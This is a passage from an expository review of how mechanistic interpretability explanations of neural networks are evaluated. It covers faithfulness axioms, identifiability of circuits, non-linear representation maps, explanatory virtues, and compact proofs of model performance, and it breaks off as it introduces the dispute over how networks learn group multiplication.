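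They divide a network $t$ into $n$ stages and require the explanation $h$ to have $n$ matching steps. The researcher also supplies two translations for each stage. The function $\alpha_i$ reads the explanation's variables from the activations after stage $i$, and $\gamma_i$ turns the variables back into activations. Let $a_i(x)$ be the network's activations after stage $i$, $h_{1..i}(x)$ the result of the explanation's first $i$ steps, and $t_{i+1..n}$ the rest of the network. For every stage $i$, each of the following has to hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on a random input $x$:

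- Prefix equivalence, $\alpha_i(a_i(x)) = h_{1..i}(x)$. When the explanation starts from the input and does all its own steps, it arrives at the values that $\alpha_i$ reads from the network.
- Component equivalence, $\alpha_i(a_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}(x)))$. When the explanation starts from the network's own values after the previous stage, its next step gives the right result.
- Prefix replaceability, $t(x) = t_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(h_{1..i}(x)))$. If the explanation does the first $i$ steps and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
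- Component replaceability, $t(x) = t_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}(x)))))$. If the explanation replaces stage $i$ only, the output stays the same.

For the addition network and the input $(1,2,3)$, the explanation's first step gives $S = 3$ and leaves $c = 3$. The equivalence axioms require $\alpha_1$ to read these two values from the activations. The replaceability axioms require that when $\gamma_1$ writes them back as activations, the network finishes the sum and outputs 6.

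Palumbo and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting failures on test inputs and reporting the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This takes little compute but requires discrete values, because two long decimals are almost never exactly equal. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but not always sufficient. The axioms also don't define what people can read. A copy of the network would satisfy them perfectly as an explanation of the network, and only the separate requirement that $h$ be written in a human-readable language rules it out.

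### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

To try out the axioms, Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer on 2-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. These two clauses are satisfiable, for example with $x_0$ true and the other two variables false. The team generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable puzzles, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, and used 60% for training. The transformer had only two blocks of layers and answered 99.76% of the test puzzles correctly.

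In the first block, the second variable of each clause receives information mostly from itself and the variable before it. The researchers concluded that this block converts the puzzle into a list of clauses and stores each clause at the position of its second variable.

The second block solves the puzzles by brute force. It has 512 hidden neurons, but only 34 of them noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". With five variables, there are 32 ways to assign true and false. Each of the 34 neurons mainly responds to puzzles that one or a few particular assignments satisfy, and together they cover all 32 assignments. The last stage works roughly like an OR, because one strongly active neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable".

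The researchers described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron, and the neuron is on if any of them satisfies the puzzle. The other is a small decision tree, which can also include exceptions. For example, the list for neuron 36 contains only the assignment with just $x_0$ and $x_1$ true. Its tree adds that the neuron stays off if the puzzle can also be satisfied with just $x_1$ and $x_3$ true.

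The table gives the error rates, $\varepsilon$, as percentages. The last column uses the trees for the previous stage.

| Axiom | Reading the clauses | Neurons as trees | Neurons as lists | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | under 0.01 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 1.3 |
| Component equivalence | under 0.01 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Component replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

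The trees describe the neurons more accurately than the lists do, with errors on 18.2% of puzzles compared with 30.9%. But when the descriptions replace the neurons, the lists change the final answer less often, 0.3% of the time compared with 1.3%. A researcher who checked only the outputs would therefore choose the lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. This is the study's best evidence that, in a real trained network, the explanation with greater behavioural faithfulness can have less explanatory faithfulness.

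The 18.2% error rate also overstates how often each neuron's tree is wrong, because a puzzle counts as an error if the description is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons. If the mistakes were independent, each tree would be wrong about 0.6% of the time.

### How the researchers' choices affect the scores

Some of these numbers depend heavily on the researchers' decisions. In the first stage, they treat "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" as the same clause. If the order has to match too, the error rises from almost zero to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since it makes no logical difference and the second block responds almost identically to both versions. But someone who saw only the score wouldn't know that it depends on this choice.

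Palumbo and colleagues' choice of activation values is harder to defend. When reading the neurons, they count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but when writing activations back, they set every neuron that should be on to 2, which is enough for one neuron to determine the answer. Without this boost, replacing the neurons changes the answer on 24.9% of puzzles with the trees and 13.5% with the lists. They suggest the network sometimes needs several moderately active neurons to answer "satisfiable". If so, the final stage is a weighted sum, and "OR" is a simplification that works partly because the test often uses stronger activations than the network produces.

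### Errors that add up

The component axioms check each step separately. According to Palumbo and colleagues, most earlier evaluations of complete explanations did too. But small errors can accumulate over many steps. If each step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the error rate after $i$ steps is only guaranteed to be at most $i\%$, which guarantees nothing after 100 steps. Even if the errors were independent, with each step wrong on 1% of inputs, all 100 steps would be right on only about 37% of inputs.

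To demonstrate the problem, the researchers damaged their explanation by making its first step replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Each puzzle has ten clauses, so this affected nearly 10% of puzzles. The component scores for the later steps didn't change, because those checks start from the network's undamaged values. But the prefix equivalence error rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the final answer.

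The damage affected the final answer less than the worst case would suggest, because an OR can often give the right result even when one input is wrong. For the same reason, even in the undamaged explanation, prefix equivalence was much better for the final answer than for the neurons. Component scores alone would not show either effect, so a complete explanation also needs an end-to-end check.

### How exact a match has to be

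The axioms are harder to apply when an explanation involves continuous quantities. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a one-block transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They concluded that the network converts each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these with trigonometric identities to get the sines and cosines for $a + b$, and picks the answer $c$ that maximises the sum of $\cos(w_k(a + b - c))$ over the five frequencies $w_k$. The cosines all reach their maximum when $c$ is the correct remainder.

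Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this as an explanation that might count as explanatorily faithful. Palumbo and colleagues tested it and found no failures, giving an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0335%. They compared the values after the second step by treating two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything later in the network and in the explanation. But when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, $\varepsilon$ was 1, the worst possible score.

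So the waves describe what the rest of the network uses from these activations, but they don't match the activations exactly. The score doesn't show how large the differences are, because a state fails if even one of its several values rounds differently. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing later effects makes the equivalence axioms less useful for checking internal steps. The axioms become more like tests of the output, which they were supposed to supplement.

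There may be no neutral way to decide how closely an explanation must match the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. A researcher who wants to steer a model may need an explanation that captures only the later effects, but someone who wants to rule out a hidden second use of the same activations would need a closer match.

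### Networks that do the same thing twice

The addition and 2-SAT networks can each be described as a single sequence of steps. Larger networks have parallel paths and sometimes compute the same thing on more than one. Palumbo and colleagues point out that this can hide mistakes in an explanation. Suppose two activations both store $a + b$, and the network can produce the right answer from either. If a test replaces one of them with the value predicted by a wrong explanation, the network can still use the other, and the output stays the same. The explanation could be wrong about both and still pass a test that replaces them one at a time.

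A stronger test would replace every combination of activations. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom for this but say that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form. Just 20 activations have more than a million combinations.

Published explanations of larger models are often not specific enough for Palumbo and colleagues' axioms. In a well-known example, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In their account, some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output. Palumbo and colleagues describe how their axioms would apply but didn't run a full test, because Wang and colleagues don't specify how the model combines heads that do the same job. It is also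 unclear whether the suppressing heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. The axioms can't settle these questions, but to apply them a researcher has to choose answers that a test can reject.

### Diagrams as explanations

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull et al., 2024) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, to generalise the idea of matching structure. It represents a model as a diagram in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the quantities that pass between them. The diagram describes only the structure, and a separate part of the definition specifies which function each box computes. An interpretation then gives the boxes and wires meanings that people understand. The approach covers decision rules, neural networks and causal models, among others.

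If the parts have such meanings, the diagram can serve as an explanation. The diagram for the addition network would have one box that adds $a$ and $b$, and a wire labelled $S$ from that box to a second one, which adds $c$. Since no wire leads from $c$ to the first box, $c$ can't affect $S$. Cutting the wire $S$ and attaching a new value corresponds to an intervention. People can also derive the model's behaviour step by step, as in algebra, by replacing parts of the diagram with equivalent parts.

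These replacements preserve what a diagram computes but not necessarily its steps. For example, since $(a + b) + c = a + (b + c)$, the addition diagram can be redrawn without $S$, but the new diagram would be wrong for a network that computes $S$ first. Finding the meanings of a diagram's parts is a separate problem. Anyone who knows a transformer's architecture can draw its boxes and wires, but most of the wires will have no label that a person would understand. Tull and colleagues leave open how to train models whose parts do have such meanings.

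## Choosing between explanations that pass the same test

Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) each explained how the same model solves an algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they describe contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that researchers need better reasons for preferring one explanation to another.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Suppose every customer of a café buys one coffee and one cake, and the receipts show only the total. The price of the coffee isn't identifiable, however many receipts we collect. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call the explanation of a given behaviour identifiable if only one explanation passes a given test.

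A test that many incompatible explanations pass is too weak to define what an explanation is. Suppose two explanations of the third bank's network both pass but locate the missed payment in different activations. An engineer who has to stop the network from using missed payments doesn't know which activations to change. An auditor who sees only one of the explanations has little reason to believe it just because it passed.

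### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two common ways of looking for explanations.

One way to explain a neural network starts with finding its circuits, the parts that still give the right answer on every input when everything else is removed. Researchers tested every possible part of a network and found 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation counts as consistent if a cut-off separates the activations for which the gate should give 1 from those for which it should give 0. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of 536 each.

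The other way starts with an algorithm. Researchers took a logical formula for XOR, looked for neurons that might store its intermediate steps, and tested each possible placement of those steps with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Testing only two formulas, they found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

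Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. This is some evidence that large models might have fewer explanations, because they have to do more with their neurons. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Any of these, combined with all the earlier layers, reproduces the network's answers, so the whole network has at least that many perfect circuits.

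### How much the explanations disagree

A full list of the 24 interpretations of one circuit, from another XOR network, shows how such numbers arise. One neuron's activation has three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1. A cut-off at −0.003 separates two 1s from the other cases, so the neuron computes NAND ("not both"). A cut-off at 0.321 separates the case with no 1s, so the same neuron computes NOR ("neither"). A second neuron can also be read either way. In half of the interpretations the first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other half they are reversed.

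The 24 interpretations use only six different sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs give every neuron the same value on all four inputs, and differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. The count of 24 therefore exaggerates how much the interpretations differ. The choice between NAND and NOR also arises partly because every variable has to be 0 or 1. "This neuron stores how many inputs are 1" would describe all three levels.

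Interchange interventions narrow the choice further. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed on this network, and in every placement that passed, the second neuron detects two 1s. Two of the four formulas differ only in which value counts as 1. But either of two other neurons can serve as "at least one input is 1" with perfect accuracy, because both carry that information. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle such cases, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

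### A map that does the work

In the XOR networks, each variable corresponds to particular neurons. Larger networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first use a reversible map to turn a layer's activations into new variables. They swap one of these variables, then apply the map in reverse to get activations again. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

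They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, under five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. Texts and digital images qualify.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
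- The network has enough neurons and layers to give every step of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost surely meet the second one, if rounding is ignored. The mortgage network doesn't meet it, because applicants with $p = 0.35$ have the same activations, $h_1 = 0.35$ and $h_2 = 0$, whether $v = 0.8$ or $v = 0.9$. All later activations are therefore the same too.

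The proof constructs a map that does most of the computation. Only countably many sets of activations occur, but a single real variable can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each new variable a different value for every set of activations. Each variable then identifies the whole input by itself, so one can read any step of any algorithm from it.

The rest of the proof deals with the swaps. Take the network that computes $a + b + c$, and suppose that it picks the most likely answer from a list. The base input is $(1,2,3)$, the source is $(4,5,9)$, and the hypothesis is that the network first computes $a + b$. After the swap, one variable identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it into any activations that aren't already in use. It chooses activations that lead to the answer 12, as the hypothesis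 predicts. For the hypothesis that the network first computes $b + c$, a different map would choose activations that lead to 15, so both hypotheses pass however the network computes the sum.

### Matching an algorithm to untrained models

The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps, using reversible neural networks of different sizes.

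Sutter and colleagues' first task takes four vectors. The answer is yes if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, it matched the early layers of a small trained network much better than the third layer. This difference seemed to show where the network stores the equalities. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, and the most complex maps reached over 80% even on an untrained network. Another algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for that algorithm.

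The other task is the one from GPT-2 small, naming the person who receives something. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

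An untrained model hasn't learned an algorithm for names, so here the score measures what the map has learned. These models also violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. Researchers should repeat their search on an untrained copy of the model and report both scores.

They should also test the map on new kinds of input. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from their training data. The theorem's map has the right answer for every possible input built in, so in principle no new input would make it fail.

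### What a linear map assumes

If only linear maps are allowed, the construction in the proof no longer works. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, while a large non-linear map was almost perfect throughout training. Allowing only linear maps also ruled out the wrong explanation of the division network, which stored $1/x_0$ and not $x_0$.

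But the restriction is only reasonable if networks encode information linearly. If they don't, the test can reject a true explanation because the map can't isolate the variable. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These examples are still consistent with Olah and Jermyn's version of the linear hypothesis, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle, for example. Other studies report information that is non-linear in a stronger sense.

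Requiring each variable to have its own neurons is an even stronger assumption. So researchers have to decide how a network might represent information before they can test what it computes, and they can't easily use the test to check that decision. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to take the success of linear maps as support for the linear hypothesis, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps, too, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case.

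### One ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a model's ur-explanation, the ideal account of its internal steps, is unique. This is most plausible if the ur-explanation is the network's own calculation. On a given input, the network computes one set of activations in one order, and neither Méloux and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues dispute this. But then the ur-explanation is no more useful than the "straightforward explanation", the full record of every step. If the ur-explanation is a compressed account, something has to determine which compression is ideal. For example, a neuron with three levels can be compressed equally well into NAND or NOR.

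Uniqueness also wouldn't help researchers find the ur-explanation. The café's coffee has exactly one price, but it can't be worked out from the receipts. Both results are about what the tests can establish, so they hold even if there is a unique ur-explanation. Explanatory faithfulness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of closeness to the ur-explanation, also needs a map, and if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for the task matches.

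They also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on which concepts the person already has and what the person wants to do. There could still be a unique ur-explanation if all these different explanations describe it. But this dependence on the person means that researchers need some other way to choose among the explanations.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the philosophers' answers into a list of explanatory virtues from four traditions. They think these properties make an explanation more likely to be true.

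- Bayesian. The accuracy of an explanation $E$ is $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability it gives to the data $x_T$ that researchers had when they devised it. Its prior, $P(E \mid B)$, is its plausibility given background knowledge $B$. Its precision is high if it concentrates its predictions on few possible observations, which makes it riskier.
- Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn. Besides accuracy, these are consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness is $P(x_I \mid E)$, where $x_I$ is data that became available only later.
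- Deutschian, after David Deutsch. An explanation should be falsifiable and hard to vary. It is hard to vary if no small edit increases $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity.
- Nomological. An explanation should appeal to general laws about neural networks. That all gases expand when heated at constant pressure is a law. That everyone on a certain school board is bald is not, even if it's true.

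The framework also rewards explanations that connect observations. The co-explanation of an explanation is

$$\log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)},$$

which compares the probability of all the data together with the product of the probabilities of the single observations. Suppose a theory says that a bank tosses a coin every morning and refuses either everyone or no one that day. It gives each refusal a probability of 1/2, but it also gives four refusals on the same day a probability of 1/2, not 1/16. Its co-explanation is therefore $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Unification, which is the same as Kuhn's scope, is the average of this quantity over the data that might occur.

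Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

### Simplicity in bits

Simplicity can mean that an explanation mentions few entities, that it has a short description, or that a short program can generate it. An explanation's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down for a reader who already knows $B$.

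Suppose the third bank records 20 yes-or-no features per applicant and still refuses if $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$. The rule needs no brackets if we write each operator before its inputs, as "OR AND $x_1$ $x_2$ $x_3$". The 20 features and two operators make 22 possible symbols, so 5 bits are enough for each symbol, and the five-symbol rule takes 25 bits. A table of the bank's decisions for every possible applicant takes 1,048,576 bits.

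A still shorter explanation is that the bank refuses if $x_3 = 1$. This takes only 5 bits but is wrong about one applicant in eight, if all combinations are equally likely. Someone who used it to record the bank's decisions would also have to record the exceptions, at an average cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 \tfrac{8}{7} \approx 0.54$$

bits per decision. After 20 decisions the total is about 16 bits, and the short explanation is ahead. After 37 it passes 25 bits, and the full rule is better from then on. This total is the quantity that defines being hard to vary, with its sign reversed and description length as $k$. Surprise accounting, a way to score heuristic explanations, adds up bits in a similar way.

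Counting the map's bits as well would partly answer Sutter and colleagues. A map that listed the right answer for each swap in the addition network would need a million entries for single-digit inputs. A map could instead compute the answers, but it would then contain its own copy of the algorithm, which also takes bits.

These measures don't always identify a single best explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no explanation close to it is better, and this can be true of several very different explanations. In the XOR network, the interpretations that exchange NAND and NOR have the same length.

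### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four methods. One is clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts that the model treats the members of each group alike. This prediction is falsifiable, and the number of groups controls how simple the explanation is, but clustering does not describe a mechanism.

Sparse autoencoders express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They do well on falsifiability, and they have some co-explanation because one dictionary has to explain all of a layer's activations. But they may be easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the model's behavior and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring simplicity by description length instead of the usual number of active features gives a principled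 dictionary size and ensures that the features are unique. If they are right, this is a case where an explanatory virtue restores identifiability. However, Ayonrinde helped develop this version, and it still assumes that features are sparse and linear.

Circuits are falsifiable and do well on faithfulness, but they do poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws. Most studies examine one circuit at a time and are not rated higher for showing that two tasks share parts. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the model's accuracy, take the most virtues into account, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

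These ratings are judgements against a rubric, not calculations from the formulas. They also compare methods, but the researcher with 45,543 interpretations has to choose among explanations from the same method.

### Truth or convenience

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the virtues are reliable signs of truth, and cite the philosopher Samuel Schindler for much of the argument. There is a good argument for simplicity when the question is what a model will output. Fewer than $2^{26}$ explanations, about 67 million, fit into 25 bits. If each wrong one has an even chance of predicting any given decision, the probability that at least one of them gets 100 decisions right by luck is below $2^{26}/2^{100}$, or less than one in $10^{22}$. A table with a million free entries can fit any 100 decisions, so its fit is no evidence that it is right.

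This argument doesn't help us choose between mechanisms. The rule $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_3) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$ takes seven symbols, or 35 bits, and agrees with the 25-bit rule on every applicant. If the network computes the longer rule, choosing the simpler one gives the wrong mechanism. The ranking also depends on the reader, because simplicity here measures how convenient a rule is to write. Someone who already has a single symbol for "$a$ or $c$, and $b$ or $c$" can write the longer rule in four symbols, or 20 bits, although nothing in the network has changed.

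If gradient descent favours simple mechanisms, then an explanation's simplicity is also evidence that it describes the network's actual mechanism. That premise needs its own support, and the small XOR network is a reason to doubt it. Two of its neurons carry the same information, so the shortest explanation would leave one of them out.

Fruitfulness is a better guide because it involves a new test. It would rule out Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, which failed on new names. XOR has only four inputs, so any new data would have to come from interventions. General laws could also help decide between explanations that pass the same test. If networks trained in a certain way always stored sums in the same form, evidence from other networks would count for or against an explanation of this one. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research has few such laws so far.

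Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network could similarly coexist if they predicted the same result for every intervention. The engineer who has to stop the third bank's network from using missed payments can check whether her two explanations do so by removing the information from each place in turn. If the network stores it in both places, removing it from one may change nothing, and she will need both explanations.

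## Explanations measured by the proofs they shorten

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test an explanation on a sample of inputs and report an average, and some wrong explanations get perfect scores. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter measure. They use the explanation to prove that the network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. They rate an explanation higher when the proof is shorter and the proven share is closer to the network's true accuracy.

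The statement to prove is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f(x, M(x))\bigr] \ge b,$$

where $M$ is the network and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average runs over all inputs, so the left side is the accuracy. The proof has two parts. One is a general theorem about a program $C$: given the weights of any network of this design, $C$ returns a number no higher than that network's accuracy. The other is a record of running $C$ on the network in question, which gives $b$. The record is far longer than the theorem, so the number of additions and multiplications in $C$ serves as the length of the proof.

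Two proofs can be written without explaining the network. In one, $C$ always returns 0, so the proof is very short but the bound is worthless. In the other, $C$ runs the network on every input, so the bound is exact but the proof is enormous. An explanation should allow a tighter bound than the first proof and a shorter proof than the second. A wrong explanation can't raise $b$ above the true accuracy, because the theorem has to hold whether or not the explanation is right. These proofs assume worst-case values for the unexplained parts of a network, whereas causal scrubbing fills them in with values from other inputs.

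### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention head and no other layers. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 480 times the weight of 35. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers and the direct route from the last number to the output have little effect. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

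Without this knowledge, a proof has to check all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences, which takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

One shortcut uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Take the sequence (5, 17, 40, 23). If we ignore the order, the lead of any wrong answer over 40 must lie between its leads on (5, 5, 40, 23) and (17, 17, 40, 23). So if the network answers 40 on both of those, it also answers 40 on the original. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the least favourable order. By the paper's algorithm, this leaves 178,816 cases. Many share intermediate results, so the calculation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than before. The average bound is 95.3%.

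That proof barely uses the fact that larger numbers get more weight, but a shorter proof relies on it. If the third number is far enough below the largest, it gets so little weight that its exact value hardly matters, and the proof can check one worst case instead of every such number. However, the proof must then count any sequence with a number just below its maximum as wrong. If the required gap were five, for example, 23% of all sequences would fail it, and the bound could not exceed 77%.

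The program can save more work on the table of attention scores, which has an entry for every pair of a last number and another number. The scores hardly depend on the last number, so the program can replace the table with a single list of 64 values and add an allowance for the error.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
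| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also replace the attention table with a list | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with the cheapest allowance for error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The last three proofs take about the same amount of computation here because the model is tiny. For larger models, the work on the attention table would grow most slowly in the last proof.

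The same approach works when there are too many inputs to check. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences, some with a larger vocabulary. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof based on three different numbers took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

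### What the measure rewards

Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models. To measure how much understanding a strategy uses, they counted its unexplained dimensions, the numbers someone would still have to look up after accepting the structure the proof assumes. The full check assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output values for each of $2^{24}$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

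More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. The single list describes the attention table better in some models than in others, and in one group of strategies this difference accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. But across all the strategies, those that used more understanding tended to give worse bounds. The strategies that use the most understanding also compress the model the most, which loses detail.

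Neither proof length nor the tightness of the bound is enough to grade an explanation. If one explanation gives a bound of 70% in two million operations and another gives 95% in 34 million, the measure doesn't rank them. It can rank two explanations only if one does at least as well as the other on both length and tightness.

The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose one part of a calculation adds the last number and another subtracts it. The total is always 0, but a program that bounds the two parts separately has to allow for $0 - 63 = -63$. A trick that separates out the shared part before bounding raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation. Applying the trick takes some knowledge of which parts of the model vary little, but a researcher who understood the model equally well and missed the trick would have scored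 about half as much.

### Small errors in the worst case

The attention table is the product of four matrices. A proof that needs even less computation would simplify each matrix separately, without multiplying them together. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound became trivial. The actual error was small, but the proof had to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the allowance orders of magnitude larger.

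A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in these matrix products is a sum of 32 terms. If the errors in the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times a single error, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 32 times a single error. The worst case is therefore about 5.7 times the typical one after one multiplication and about 180 times after three. The gap would be even larger in a deep network, which has many more steps.

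An explanation could prevent this by showing why the errors cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, because the errors have no structure to describe. That would be a serious problem for the measure, since people could understand everything in a network that can be understood and still prove nothing about its accuracy. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one, which means accepting arguments that fall short of proof.

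Even a single layer of neurons can cause trouble. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier work had described the waves that enter and leave the layer of 512 neurons, but had found out what the layer does only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\bigl(0, \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\bigr)\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

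Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer and $k$ is the frequency of a wave. Each neuron corresponds to one angle $\phi$ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side has the same form as the cosines in Nanda and colleagues' explanation, so it picks out the correct remainder.

When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the rectangles missed the true integral by only 3% to 5% of its average size. Using the weights alone, they could only prove an error bound of 48% to 70%. They call any bound below 100% informative, but a naive bound of 85% is the fairer comparison. Rectangles that are too dense in one place partly make up for a shortage next to it, and the researchers know of no efficient way to calculate this effect. Although the explanation is about as good as anyone could hope for, the proof still overstates the error by a factor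 of 11 to 16. It also covers only this layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

In searching for a complete account, Yip and colleagues also found that the formula fitted the networks' final outputs less well than an older, simpler one. They traced the difference to a second set of waves at twice the main frequencies, which helps the network when the main waves barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

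### The two rival explanations

Proofs have also helped with the dispute that led Ayonrinde and Jaburi to ask for better ways of choosing between explanations. The dispute is about networks that learn to combine rearrangements. In the main case, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place, and treats the members of a set alike.

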